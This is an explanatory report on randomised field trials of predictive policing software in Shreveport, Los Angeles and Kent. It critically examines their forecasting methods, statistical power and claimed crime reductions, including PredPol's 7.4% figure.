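# Randomised trials of predictive policing software: effects on crime and the difficulty of estimating small-area effects

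## What the software does and what a trial of it has to measure

Predictive policing means deciding where to send police based on statistical forecasts of where and when crime is likely. A computer program picks out a handful of city blocks for the coming shift, and patrol officers spend their spare time there in the hope of deterring a burglary or a car theft. (Some departments have also scored individuals for their risk of offending, a different practice with a different record.) The idea took hold around 2009, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson recounted in the National Academies workshop proceedings *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), and American departments adopted it quickly. Evidence on whether it reduces crime came more slowly. The few randomised field trials ran in Shreveport (Louisiana), Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Montevideo between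 2011 and the early 2020s.

### From crime reports to a patrol map

The programs use different statistical methods but follow much the same steps. They take in the department's records of reported crimes, with the type, date, time and address of each. They divide the city into a grid, usually of square cells 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side, roughly a city block. They score every cell for the coming shift or day and mark the few with the highest scores on a map as prediction boxes, which officers receive at roll call. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the Los Angeles trial, in which the program ran at four in the morning on the previous 365 days of crime data and produced twenty boxes at a time for each police division.

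The programs differ mainly in how they score cells. The Los Angeles program, the basis of the commercial product PredPol, used only past crimes. It added a temporary increase after each recent crime to a long-run rate for each cell, an approach modelled on earthquake aftershocks. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that HunchLab, the program used in Philadelphia, could also use the density of bus stops and schools, the share of vacant houses and the day of the week. Philadelphia called its boxes mission grids.

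Hot spots policing is older than predictive policing and has much better evidence behind it. It concentrates police on small places with high recorded crime. Analysts usually choose these places from a map of the past year or more and then keep them fixed, whereas a forecast can change them. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020), which reports the Pittsburgh trial, distinguishes chronic hot spots, where crime stays high for years, from temporary ones, where it flares up over something like a gang dispute and then dies down. The case for software rests largely on predicting the temporary ones, since a crime map is enough to find the chronic ones.

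In practice, the two approaches overlap. In *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008) treat a hot spot map as a basic forecast, since police who patrol last year's burglary sites expect more burglaries there. The software's boxes also move little. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of them were in the same place the next day and 75% were still there fifteen days later. Only 27% of the human analyst's boxes were in the same place a day later, so the software came closer to conventional hot spots policing than the analyst did. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared ten forecasting models and found that a twelve-month average of crimes in each cell was the most accurate for chronic hot spots. They needed a neural network only for temporary ones. A National Academies committee that reviewed the evidence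 concluded in *Proactive Policing* (2018) that it remained difficult to distinguish predictive policing from hot spots policing.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says the software works may mean that it forecasts crime better than an analyst does, that officers go where it sends them, or that crime falls as a result. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Mohler and colleagues investigated each one separately.

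Researchers can test a program's forecasts without involving the police, by running it on old data and checking where later crimes occurred. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that 155 of the 161 studies in his review only tested algorithms on past data. The newest studies often do the same. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found PredPol generally more accurate than hot spot maps on Baltimore data, but a simulation can't measure whether patrols deter real offenders.

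A trial has to measure dosage, the amount of time police actually spend in the flagged areas. Dosage tends to fall short of the plan because officers also have to answer emergency calls and process arrests. Police in Pittsburgh planned to spend 45 minutes per hot spot per day but spent 35.5. In Philadelphia, police cars had no location tracking, so researchers had to ride along on 101 shifts to estimate roughly where officers spent their time.

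The effect on crime depends on what officers do in a box and on whether any would-be offender notices. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), the districts that tried forecasting produced their maps much as planned but put inconsistent effort into acting on them. Disappointing crime results in such a trial could be due to the forecasts, the patrols or both.

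### The predictive accuracy index

The remaining definitions use an invented example. A 150-metre grid divides a police district of 45 square kilometres into 2,000 cells, and a program flags 20 of them each day. Over 100 days the district records 500 burglaries and thefts, 25 of them in cells flagged on the day of the crime.

The hit rate is 25 out of 500, or 5%. On its own that number means little, because a program could reach 100% by flagging the whole district. Chainey and colleagues therefore proposed the predictive accuracy index (PAI), the share of crime caught in the flagged area divided by the share of land flagged:

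PAI = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N the number in the whole district, a the size of the flagged area and A the size of the district. In the example, 5% of crime falls in 1% of the land, so the PAI is 5. Boxes placed at random would have a PAI of about 1.

The index can rise when a program flags less land. If four of the 25 crimes fell in the top-ranked box, a program that flagged only that box would catch 0.8% of crime in 0.05% of the land, for a PAI of 16, but would miss the other 21 crimes. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) makes this objection and proposes a version of the index that penalises flagging too little. The index also depends on the land around the boxes. Adding 45 square kilometres of crime-free farmland to the district would double the PAI to 10, with the same boxes and the same burglaries. Something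 similar happened in the Los Angeles study, which also tested the forecasts in the English county of Kent. The program caught 9.8% of crime in Maidstone, a Kent division of 393 square kilometres, and 4.7% in Southwest Los Angeles, which covers 34. Maidstone's hit rate was about twice as high, but its PAI was 24 times as high (85.2 against 3.5).

Neither the hit rate nor the PAI measures crime prevented. The Kent forecasts never went to patrol officers, so the boxes with the highest PAI in the study cannot have prevented any crime. Successful patrols lower the PAI. If officers in the invented district deterred 10 of the 25 crimes, the boxes would hold 15 crimes out of 490 and the PAI would drop to about 3. In Southwest Los Angeles the program's hit rate was 4.7% on days when officers were not given its boxes and 3.9% on days when they patrolled them. Deterrence would produce a difference in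 this direction, but the gap is eight crimes in nearly a thousand and could easily be due to chance.

A forecast that comfortably beats chance may still be too weak to act on. In *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, Wheeler (2019) found that homicide predictions were better than random, but police would have had to cover a very large number of areas to reach a substantial share of the killings.

### Why the trials use a lottery

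Crime fluctuates on its own, and departments tend to try new tools where it has recently been high, which is where it is most likely to fall anyway. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that after Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% there and rose in the zones without it. The software may have caused this difference, but crime in the two zones may have been about to fall anyway, or their commanders may have been keener. Assigning the software at random addresses this problem because, on average, it spreads such differences evenly between the areas with and without the software.

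The group without the software still has police. Mohler and colleagues note that a true placebo, an area with no policing, would be neither practical nor ethical, and Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the Philadelphia trial, told the National Academies workshop that "the comparison point is not no policing." Most of the trials compare the software with ordinary police targeting. Shreveport's control districts also had extra overtime money, which they used for operations against clusters of recent property crime. In Los Angeles, officers on control days patrolled boxes that an analyst had drawn. The Montevideo trial also compared software with local analysts. If crime is equal in both groups of such a trial, the software added nothing to what the department already did, but the patrols may have prevented a good deal of crime in both groups.

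The Philadelphia and Pittsburgh trials instead tested forecasts and the patrols that went with them as a package, and their control areas had neither. In Pittsburgh, control hot spots received 1.9 proactive patrols a week, against 12.9 in the treated ones. A fall in crime under that design is evidence that sending patrols to predicted places reduces crime. It does not show that the software predicted better than a pin map, since the same patrols might have reduced crime as much if a pin map had directed them.

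### What to draw lots over

The unit of randomisation is whatever the lottery assigns to treatment or control.

Trials that randomise whole police districts are the simplest to run. Every officer in a district gets the same instructions, the boxes can move from day to day, and a burglar who moves two streets over usually stays inside the same district. But a city has few districts, and they differ a lot. Shreveport's trial had six. Philadelphia's had twenty, which the researchers sorted into five groups of four by income, racial make-up and seriousness of crime. They then randomly assigned treatments within each group, so that no treatment would get all the quiet districts.

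The Los Angeles trial randomised days. Each day the analyst and the program both placed their boxes, and a random number then decided which set officers received. The maps looked alike, so officers could not tell which set they had. This gave 510 units across three divisions, with the same officers working the same streets under both conditions. The design assumes that one day's patrols do not affect the next day's crime. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours, which makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove it. Randomising by day also cannot detect a benefit that builds up over months, because both conditions would share it.

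Experiments in hot spots policing have mostly randomised hot spots. Researchers list them, pair similar ones and pick one of each pair at random to treat, as in an earlier Philadelphia trial of foot patrol that treated 60 of 120 hot spots. This yields more units than randomising districts, and it measures crime exactly where the police were. But the list must stay fixed, so the design is unsuitable for testing a forecast that changes every morning.

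A street segment, the stretch of street between two intersections, is smaller still. A city has thousands of segments, so the hot spot experiments in Bogotá and Medellín could randomise many of them. Officers and residents recognise segments as places, and criminologists understand fairly well how crime arises on them. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, a re-examination of the Philadelphia trial, object that a good deal of crime happens on the corners between segments, and that the two ends of one block can differ. Each segment also sees very little crime, and a treated segment may lie around the corner from its control.

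In the Pittsburgh trial, researchers split each of six police zones in half and moved the patrols from one half to the other every week, so that each half served as its own comparison.

### Reading a result

Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether officers in the invented district get the program's boxes or work as before, and that after 200 days each condition has been used on 100 days.

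On some software days, emergency calls will keep every officer out of the boxes. An intention-to-treat comparison still counts these as software days, because it groups days by their random assignment, regardless of what the police then did. Grouping days by how much time officers spent in the boxes would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, because officers have the most time for boxes on quiet days, and quiet days may have less crime to begin with.

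Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with adequate power. If about 500 crimes are expected in each set of 100 days, and crimes arrive independently of one another, the minimum detectable effect in the invented district is a fall of roughly 85 crimes, or 17%. Only 25 of the 500 crimes are expected inside the boxes. Officers could prevent all of them and the trial would still probably report no significant difference, unless the deterrence reached well beyond the boxes. Counting only the crimes inside the boxes removes much of the noise but runs into a floor effect, where counts are so close to zero that there is little crime left to prevent or measure. The twenty boxes are already near that floor, with one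 crime every four days among them.

Spillover, which statisticians call interference, is an effect of policing one place or time on crime in another. Burglars who see a patrol car may break into a house three streets away or come back the next day, which is called displacement. Or they may give up for the week, so that the neighbouring streets get quieter too, which is called diffusion of benefits. Displacement into the control group makes a treatment look better than it is, while diffusion into it makes the treatment look worse. The National Academies committee reported that hot spots studies that have checked adjacent areas tend to find diffusion, but it found no comparable evidence about crime across a whole city.

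## Shreveport, 2012: forecast maps against ordinary crime maps

The first published randomised trial of predictive policing took place between June and December 2012 in Shreveport, a city with a medium-sized police department. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND, an American policy research institute, evaluated it and published their results in 2014, a year before the results of the Los Angeles trial, which had begun earlier. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, paid for the Shreveport trial. According to the R Street Institute, the same agency funded seven police departments to develop forecasting models in 2009, and in 2011 it backed field trials in Shreveport and in Chicago, where the model scored people instead of places.

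Shreveport's police already used a form of hot spots policing. When a cluster of burglaries or thefts appeared, a district could ask for overtime money and send in extra officers. The department's analysts thought this was too slow, because by the time headquarters had noticed a cluster, issued a bulletin and sent a team, the problem had probably moved. Their programme, Predictive Intelligence Led Operational Targeting (PILOT), relied on the theory that minor disorder such as vandalism is an early sign of more serious crime.

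### A forecast built in-house

The analysts built the forecast themselves with general-purpose statistics and mapping software. They first forecast crime for whole districts and patrol beats, then decided these areas were too large for officers to act on. Shortly before the trial, they switched to cells 400 feet (about 120 metres) on a side.

For each cell they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The event here was at least one property crime in the cell during the coming month, and property crime meant burglary and theft at homes and businesses, theft from vehicles and theft of vehicles. The method multiplies each of a cell's characteristics (x) by a weight (b) estimated from past data, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

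p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇))

Three of the seven characteristics were counts of property crime in the cell: over the previous six months, over the previous 14 days, and in the same month a year earlier, to allow for seasonal variation. The others were the presence of residents on probation or parole and six-month counts of disorder calls, vandalism and juvenile arrests. The list in an appendix to the evaluation includes at-risk buildings and omits juvenile arrests. Each month the analysts updated the data but not the weights. They coloured a cell orange if its probability was between 40 and 60% and red if it was higher.

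The analysts had also tried risk terrain modelling, which counts how many risk factors are present in each cell. That produced large patches that the police already knew about. The regression produced smaller, more scattered patches, including some blocks the police had overlooked, so the analysts chose it.

When tested before the trial on crimes from the second half of 2011, the regression's orange and red cells together contained 48% of property crime, and the red cells alone contained 25%. RAND does not report how much land the cells covered, so readers cannot calculate a predictive accuracy index. Including near misses within 400 feet of a red cell raised the 25% to 49%, but the 400-foot margin around an isolated cell covers about seven times the cell's area.

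The forecast probabilities were much too high. Orange and red cells, which the model gave at least a 40% chance of a crime in a given month, had one in only 20% of months. Red cells, which it gave at least a 60% chance, had one in 25%. A model can overstate probabilities and still rank cells correctly, so the map had some use. But red cells were not much more likely to have a crime than the flagged cells as a whole, so the colours were little help to officers choosing among them.

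### Six districts and two kinds of map

Shreveport has thirteen police districts. The department left out the three with the least crime, put the four with the most crime in one block and put the other six in a second block. A lottery assigned two districts from the first block and one from the second to PILOT, and the same numbers to control. In the evaluation, A, B and C are the treated districts and D, E and F are their matched controls. The trial ran for 29 weeks, from 4 June to 21 December.

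Over the previous three years, the treated districts had averaged 141 property crimes per square mile and the control districts 133. The treated districts also had 45% more calls about drugs. RAND tested these differences and found none statistically significant, but with only three districts on each side, the test could have detected only very large differences.

Officers in the control districts spent their overtime on clusters of recent crimes from an ordinary crime map, and officers in the treated districts spent theirs on the orange and red cells of the forecast map. Control districts could also call in a citywide response unit, which the treated districts could not use during the trial. The trial was meant to compare the two maps, not to test the effect of extra police.

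In practice, the trial compared more than the two kinds of map. From August, at officers' request, the analysts added recent crimes, suspicious-activity calls, field interviews and the previous days' patrols to the forecast maps, and updated them daily. Officers in the treated districts also questioned residents and victims more. If crime had clearly fallen, it would have been hard to tell whether the forecast was responsible.

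### No detectable difference

RAND compared each district's property crime during the trial with the same seven months of 2011. The average per district fell from 357 to 318 in the treated districts and from 324 to 300 in the controls. The fall was 16 crimes larger in the treated districts, about 5% of the number otherwise expected. The standard error of that difference was 53.6.

The conventional margin of uncertainty, two standard errors either way, runs from about 123 fewer crimes per treated district to about 91 more, or from a fall of over a third to a rise of over a quarter. RAND writes at one point that the result means PILOT did not reduce property crime, which is too strong. The results support only its more careful wording elsewhere, that there is no statistical evidence of a reduction.

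The evaluation offers three explanations for the null result. The trial may have had too little statistical power to detect a real effect. The department may not have carried out the programme as planned. Or the theory may have been wrong, so the programme would have failed even if officers had followed it perfectly.

The trial had low statistical power. Each district had only about 50 property crimes a month, and that figure typically varied by about 10 either way. With six districts over seven months, RAND had 42 monthly observations. It calculated that property crime in the treated districts would have had to fall by 16.1 a month, or about 30%, for the trial to have 80% power, but it fell by only 5.7. Since crime in the control districts fell by 3.4 a month anyway, PILOT itself would have had to prevent about 13 crimes a month, a quarter of the usual level. That would be a large effect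 for a new map when the control officers were already patrolling recent clusters of crime.

RAND estimated the trial's actual statistical power at between 10 and 30%. The lower estimate assumes that the true effect equals the observed one, so it adds little to the non-significant result. The 30% estimate is more useful but probably still optimistic, because the calculation treats the 42 monthly figures as independent evidence. The lottery assigned only six districts, and each district keeps the same streets and commander from month to month.

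The six districts could have been randomly assigned in only twelve ways, because there were six ways to split the four high-crime districts and two ways to split the other pair. Even if the maps had no effect, there was a one-in-twelve chance, about 8%, of drawing the assignment that made them look most effective. A test based only on the random assignment could therefore never have met the usual 5% standard, however much crime fell.

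A null result was therefore likely whether or not PILOT worked, and it can't help distinguish between the other two explanations. The evidence on those comes from RAND researchers interviewing officers, sitting in on roll calls and riding along on patrols.

### Two commands, two programmes

The plan depended on monthly meetings at which commanders from across the department would look at the forecasts and agree on tactics. The meetings never happened, but some later accounts describe them as having taken place. Hollywood (2017), in *Evaluation of the Shreveport, Louisiana Predictive Policing Programs, 2011-2012*, the catalogue entry for the trial's archived data, describes the department as setting its tactics in monthly planning meetings. *Micro Places*, a summary in the research database of George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, also reports that the meetings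 took place.

Without the meetings, each command did what it thought best. Districts A and B shared a command, which sent out two cars, each with two officers who were excused from answering emergency calls. A dedicated sergeant supervised them. They stopped people for minor violations, typically walking in the road where there was a sidewalk, which officers took as a sign that someone might be casing houses. They ran names through databases, arrested people with warrants or serious records, and politely asked everyone else for information about local burglaries. The command told officers to aim for fewer crimes and better arrests, not more arrests.

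District C's command also ran one of the control districts. It accepted any officer who volunteered and put out two cars, each with one officer who answered calls between patrols. Its commander thought drugs were behind the district's burglaries, so officers concentrated on truants and the narcotics trade. The treatment programmes therefore differed greatly, and averaging a strong treatment with a weak one makes an effect harder to detect.

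Officers in the treated districts worked 1,149 overtime hours in June, 1,316 in July and 1,143 in August, but only 410 in September, and hours never recovered. Field interview cards, which officers filled in when they stopped someone, fell from 274 in July to 32 in October. In Districts A and B the causes were holidays, illness and injuries. In District C, officers preferred other overtime, and too few cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer. Some also thought driving to another hot spot to ask questions wasted fuel. No one told the researchers that hours had fallen because the programme was working. The department had planned to stop in November and continued into December only because it had grant money left.

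The department recorded overtime hours on PILOT but not how many of them officers spent inside orange and red cells, so the exact dosage is unknown. In District C, officers spent some of the overtime on emergency calls.

There is also some evidence that the theory was at fault. The analysts first ran the forecast several times a week but almost immediately cut this to once a month because the flagged cells hardly changed. On a ride-along in Districts A and B, researchers heard officers looking at a new map say that they already knew where the hot spots were. The same officers valued PILOT for its focused patrols and better contact with residents, not for its maps. District C's commander said that unless a forecast could be much more specific about when and where a crime would happen, officers could only respond with ordinary hot spot patrols.

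Officers said that residents had started waving at patrol cars and phoning in tips, and that the maps made it easier to plan a shift. But the programme involved stopping many people for walking in the road, and RAND interviewed police and not residents, so the reported improvement in community relations is the police's own view.

### The 35% fall in one command

The Shreveport result that most favours predictive policing is a 35% fall in property crime in Districts A and B, compared with their controls, over the first four months. The fall was statistically significant, but it was found by searching the data after the main result had come out null. The table gives the monthly figures. The crime columns show the change from the same month of 2011 minus the change in the matched control district, so a negative number favours PILOT. The figures for A and B are averages of the two districts.

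| Month (2012) | Overtime hours, A and B | Crime against controls, A and B | Overtime hours, C | Crime against control, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 906 | −18.5 | 243 | +18 |
| July | 886 | −26.5 | 430 | +29 |
| August | 883 | −21.5 | 261 | −1 |
| September | 364 | −27.0 | 46 | −12 |
| October | 367 | −11.0 | 51 | +14 |
| November | 394 | +20.0 | 52 | +12 |
| December | 263 | +30.5 | 88 | 0 |

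Over all seven months, the advantage in districts A and B shrinks to 7.7 crimes a month per district, which is not significant. In November and December, A and B did worse than their controls, possibly because the control districts greatly increased their own special operations to stop thefts of Christmas presents. If so, the reversal reflects the extra police hours in the control districts rather than the effect of the maps.

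RAND's summary describes the first four months as a period of high effort and the last three as one of low effort, and the National Institute of Justice repeats this. The description suggests that crime fell while officers were working hard and rose when they stopped, but overtime in A and B dropped by 59% in September, the high-effort month with the largest apparent benefit. The evaluation justifies counting September by suggesting that police hours affect crime a month later, citing other research that found such a delay. But its own test for a delay used only 14 monthly observations, and the correlation was not significant by the usual standard. The evaluators also chose the four-month window partly by looking at how hours and crime had moved during the trial, which makes a window that favours the programme more likely.

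Crime fell more in District B than in District A over the four months, by 27.5 crimes a month against 19.3, even though officers filed only 31 field interview cards for District B and 413 for District A. Some of the gap in cards may come from record-keeping, because the two districts ran joint patrols and the department booked most of the hours to District A.

The evaluation is cautious about the finding. It included 18 comparisons on the same data, enough that one or two will often look significant by chance. Two comparisons remained significant after a correction for this, both indicating a larger fall in A and B than elsewhere, but the correction does not account for the choice of window. A more serious problem is that the gap between the two groups of districts had widened just as much several times since 2007, before PILOT existed.

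Even if the fall was more than luck, there is no way to tell what caused it. Districts A and B shared one command, with one lieutenant and one team of picked officers, so they count as a single case. That command differed from the controls in using forecast maps, but also in having a team free from emergency calls, and in anything else that happened in those neighbourhoods that summer, such as the arrest of a prolific burglar. District C had the same kind of map and did slightly worse than its control, which, if anything, is a reason to credit the command rather than the forecast.

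In *Predictive Policing*, a guide for police departments published in September 2013, RAND reported that major property crime fell by more than 40%, relative to controls, in Shreveport's Districts 7 and 8 while PILOT was running there. The tactics it describes match those of the A and B command. RAND warned that the results were preliminary, and the finished evaluation, a year later, found a large effect in only part of the data.

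### A saving that came from missing hours

RAND estimated that PILOT cost 6 to 10% less than the control districts' operations. Its best estimates for the seven months were $192,742 for PILOT and $211,253 for the control districts. The PILOT figure includes officers' overtime, vehicles and about 580 extra hours of analysts' and clerks' time, but not the year of planning before the trial. The software cost nothing because the department already owned the licences.

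The estimate assumes that the control districts' spending shows what the treated districts would have spent without PILOT. The department considered this reasonable because districts get overtime money in response to crime and the two groups had similar crime levels. But it had no record of either group's hours before the trial, so nobody could check the assumption.

The larger problem is that the saving depends on the treated districts having worked fewer officer hours than the controls, 5,233 against 5,999. They worked fewer because they couldn't find enough officers. With equal hours, the analysts' extra time would have made PILOT the more expensive option. The department also had no record of the control officers' ranks, so the evaluation assumed their overtime pay averaged $33.75 an hour, while the treated districts actually paid $32.04. With equal pay, the saving drops to about $8,000,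 or 4%.

PILOT's lower cost is a saving only if the results were as good. RAND concludes that PILOT cost less without affecting crime, but the trial could not rule out that it raised crime in the treated districts by a quarter or cut it by a third.

The department had decided against commercial forecasting software partly because of the price, but making the maps by hand took a great deal of work. RAND judged that the department could not have kept this up for much more than six months. In January 2025 the City of Shreveport credited its recent progress against crime partly to a Real-Time Crime Center with more than 1,700 camera feeds. Atlas of Surveillance's *Shreveport Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, lists the department as a user of predictive policing software, but it is unclear whether this refers to PILOT.

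## Los Angeles and Kent, 2011 to 2013: the PredPol algorithm against crime analysts

The most quoted result in predictive policing, a 7.4% fall in crime, comes from a trial that ran in Los Angeles from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day, George Mohler and colleagues gave patrol officers a map of prediction boxes drawn by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, and they reported that the algorithm's maps led to the fall. Mohler and another of the researchers, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, founded a company, PredPol, to sell the algorithm. According to the R Street Institute, PredPol's software became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States.

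The Los Angeles trial had a much better design than Shreveport's, because it randomly assigned 510 days instead of six districts. A second test, in Kent in early 2013, only compared the algorithm's crime forecasts with an analyst's. Together the two tests are good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did. The 7.4% figure is much less well supported, because it does not come from the random assignment.

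### The aftershock model

When the trial began, the San Francisco Bay Area radio station KALW (2011) reported the observation behind the algorithm: after a break-in, the same house and its neighbours face a much higher risk of another. Earthquakes cluster in a similar way, and seismologists describe them with an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. The Los Angeles version gives each box an intensity, which is the number of crimes per day to expect there at a given moment:

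λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here n is the box, t is the current time, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in that box.

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which represents the lasting features that attract thieves to a place, such as an unlit car park. The program has no data on such features, so it estimates μ from the crimes in the box over the previous 365 days.

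The second term models aftershocks. Each crime immediately raises the intensity by θω, and the increase then fades exponentially. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers directly, and 1/ω is the average delay in days before they happen. If θ is below 1, every chain of aftershocks dies out.

In an invented example, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, so five crimes trigger one more on average, with a mean delay of ten days. A supermarket car park has a background rate of 0.03 crimes a day, or 11 a year, and no recent crimes, so its intensity is also 0.03. A quiet residential block has a background rate of 0.005, or about two crimes a year. A burglary on the block yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) = 0.018, which raises its intensity to 0.023, still below the car park's. Another burglary there three days ago would add 0.015, and the total of 0.038 would put the block ahead. After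 a week with no more burglaries, the two additions shrink to 0.009 and 0.007, and the block's total falls to 0.021, below the car park's again. The program ranked every box in a division by intensity and flagged the top twenty.

This version of the model calculates each box's intensity only from crimes in that box. A burglary across the road adds nothing if it falls in another box, although the risk to neighbours is part of the reason for using such a model.

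The program also needs values for μ, θ and ω. These are hard to estimate because police reports don't show which crimes were aftershocks. The program uses a method called expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each crime was an aftershock of an earlier one. This is the share of the intensity at that moment that came from the earlier crime. The rest is the probability that the crime was a background crime.
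2. In the maximisation step, it treats those probabilities as fractions of crimes and uses them to recalculate μ, θ and ω.

Suppose the residential block had burglaries on days 100, 103 and 300 of the past year, and the program starts from the values above. Just before the second burglary, the background contributed 0.005 to the intensity and the first burglary contributed 0.015, so the probability that the second was an aftershock was 0.015 ÷ 0.020, or about 75%. The first had nothing before it and the third came more than six months after the second, so both count as background. The expected totals are therefore 2.25 background crimes and 0.75 aftershocks. The new background rate is 2.25 ÷ 365 = 0.0062 a day, and the new θ is 0.75 aftershocks ÷ 3 crimes = 0.25. The only likely aftershock came after three days, so the new ω is 1/3. With these values, the probability that the second burglary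 was an aftershock rises to 83%, and the program repeats the steps until the values stop changing much. In the trial, it estimated θ and ω from all the boxes together and repeated the whole calculation every morning.

The researchers chose the size of the boxes and the length of the crime history by judgement. They used 150-metre boxes because that was about the size of a city block in Foothill, the first division in the trial, and a year of data because earlier hot spots studies had used one or two years.

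### Two maps a day

In each Los Angeles division, a crime analyst spent an hour and a half to two hours a day studying crime maps and recent reports, then placed boxes on an online map. The analysts mostly worked from the past week's crimes, as the department usually did. The program placed the same number of boxes on a separate map. North Hollywood and Southwest had twenty boxes for each 12-hour shift, and Foothill had twenty for each 24 hours.

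The trial ran in Foothill from 7 November 2011 to 27 April 2012, in North Hollywood from 31 March to 14 September 2012, and in Southwest from 16 May 2012 to 10 January 2013. The researchers dropped the 68 days on which an analyst was absent, 48 of them in Foothill. They dropped these days regardless of which map had been randomly assigned, so the exclusions should not have favoured either the algorithm or the analysts.

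The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which made up 55% of reported crime in the city. Commanders told officers to "get in the box" when they had time and to use their own judgement once there. Officers logged their arrivals and departures on the terminals in their cars. The average stop lasted 20 minutes. Officers in a division spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the boxes on algorithm days and 552 on analyst days, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Nobody recorded what officers did during the stops.

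The two maps looked alike, so officers who believed in the software could not try harder on the days it was used. Some may still have guessed that there were two kinds of map, because in Southwest the algorithm's boxes were tightly clustered and the analyst's were scattered across the division.

### The algorithm forecast better

Patrols can prevent the crimes that a forecast predicts, so the researchers tested each method on days when officers did not have its boxes. In Southwest, they tested the algorithm on analyst days and the analyst on algorithm days. In Kent, officers never had any boxes, so they tested both methods against the same 58 days of crimes.

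| Division | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 2.2 |

The Southwest gap would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The Kent gaps are less certain than Mohler and colleagues suggest, because they used one-tailed tests, which count only a gap in the algorithm's favour as evidence. A two-tailed test would put each Kent division just outside the usual 5% standard. But the algorithm had 99 hits to the analyst's 65 across the two divisions, which is unlikely to be luck. It also had a hit rate 1.7 to 2.1 times as high in all three Los Angeles divisions on the days when officers were patrolling its boxes.

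It is less clear how demanding a benchmark the analysts were for the algorithm. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day placing 80 boxes, mostly around the homes, workplaces and associates of known offenders. In Los Angeles, between 8 and 19% of the analysts' boxes, depending on the division, were in places with no crime during the entire trial. The researchers suspect that people struggle to keep twenty places in mind at once.

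The researchers also compared the analysts with a simple map of the past seven days' crimes. No analyst was significantly better than the map, and in Southwest the map would have caught 27 crimes, while the analyst caught 20. The algorithm, which used a year of data, therefore beat analysts whose forecasts were about as good as a one-week pin map. The trial did not include a one-year pin map, which would have been a harder test. Such a map would probably have flagged many of the same places, since 62% of the algorithm's Southwest boxes were still in place thirty days later. In reply, Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work on historical data in which models of this kind forecast better than maps of chronic hot spots. They also note that a chronic hot spot map is their model without the aftershock term.

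Even the better forecasts rarely flagged a box where a crime then occurred. Over the 117 days of the Southwest test, the algorithm flagged 4,680 boxes, and 46 crimes occurred in them, so about 99 in 100 flagged boxes had no target crime during their shift.

### Where the 7.4% comes from

The researchers estimated the effect on crime with a regression. For each day in each division, they modelled the number of target crimes as

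crimes = μ + β × patrol minutes + error

Here μ is the division's expected number of crimes on a day when no officer enters a box (not the same μ as in the aftershock model), and β is the change in crime per minute officers spend in the boxes. They fitted the equation separately to algorithm days and analyst days.

| | Change in crimes per 10,000 patrol minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm days | −9.78 | 4.27 |
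| Analyst days | −4.66 | 5.13 |

On algorithm days, this is about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average patrol level of about 31 minutes per box per day, that means 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction from the 58.17 weekly crimes estimated from the regression for no patrol. The same calculation for analyst days gives a 3.5% reduction.

The 7.4% is therefore the difference in crime between an algorithm day with average patrol and a hypothetical day when no officers visited the boxes. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's website for rating crime programmes, wrongly describes it as the difference between the algorithm and the analysts.

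Officers received their maps at random, but the time they spent in the boxes was not randomised. They had more time on quiet days, which could produce a downward slope in crime against patrol time even if patrols had no effect. Mohler and colleagues found that the lengths of the stops followed the pattern expected if incoming calls were ending them, and concluded that calls probably controlled how much time officers had. The bias could also run the other way if officers spent more time in the boxes when crime was high.

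Patrol time in Foothill and Southwest also rose during the trial. The regression has no term for date or season, so if crime there fell over the same months for another reason, the estimated effect of patrols would include that fall.

The researchers argue that because they randomised the days, patrol time was independent of which map officers had. That is roughly true, but the regression requires patrol time to be independent of everything else that affects crime that day, which randomising the maps cannot ensure.

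The comparison between the two slopes is a better argument. Busy days should distort both slopes in the same way, yet the slope was 2.1 times as steep on algorithm days as on analyst days, about the same ratio as in the accuracy tests. If the algorithm's boxes contain twice as much crime, patrolling them should prevent about twice as much.

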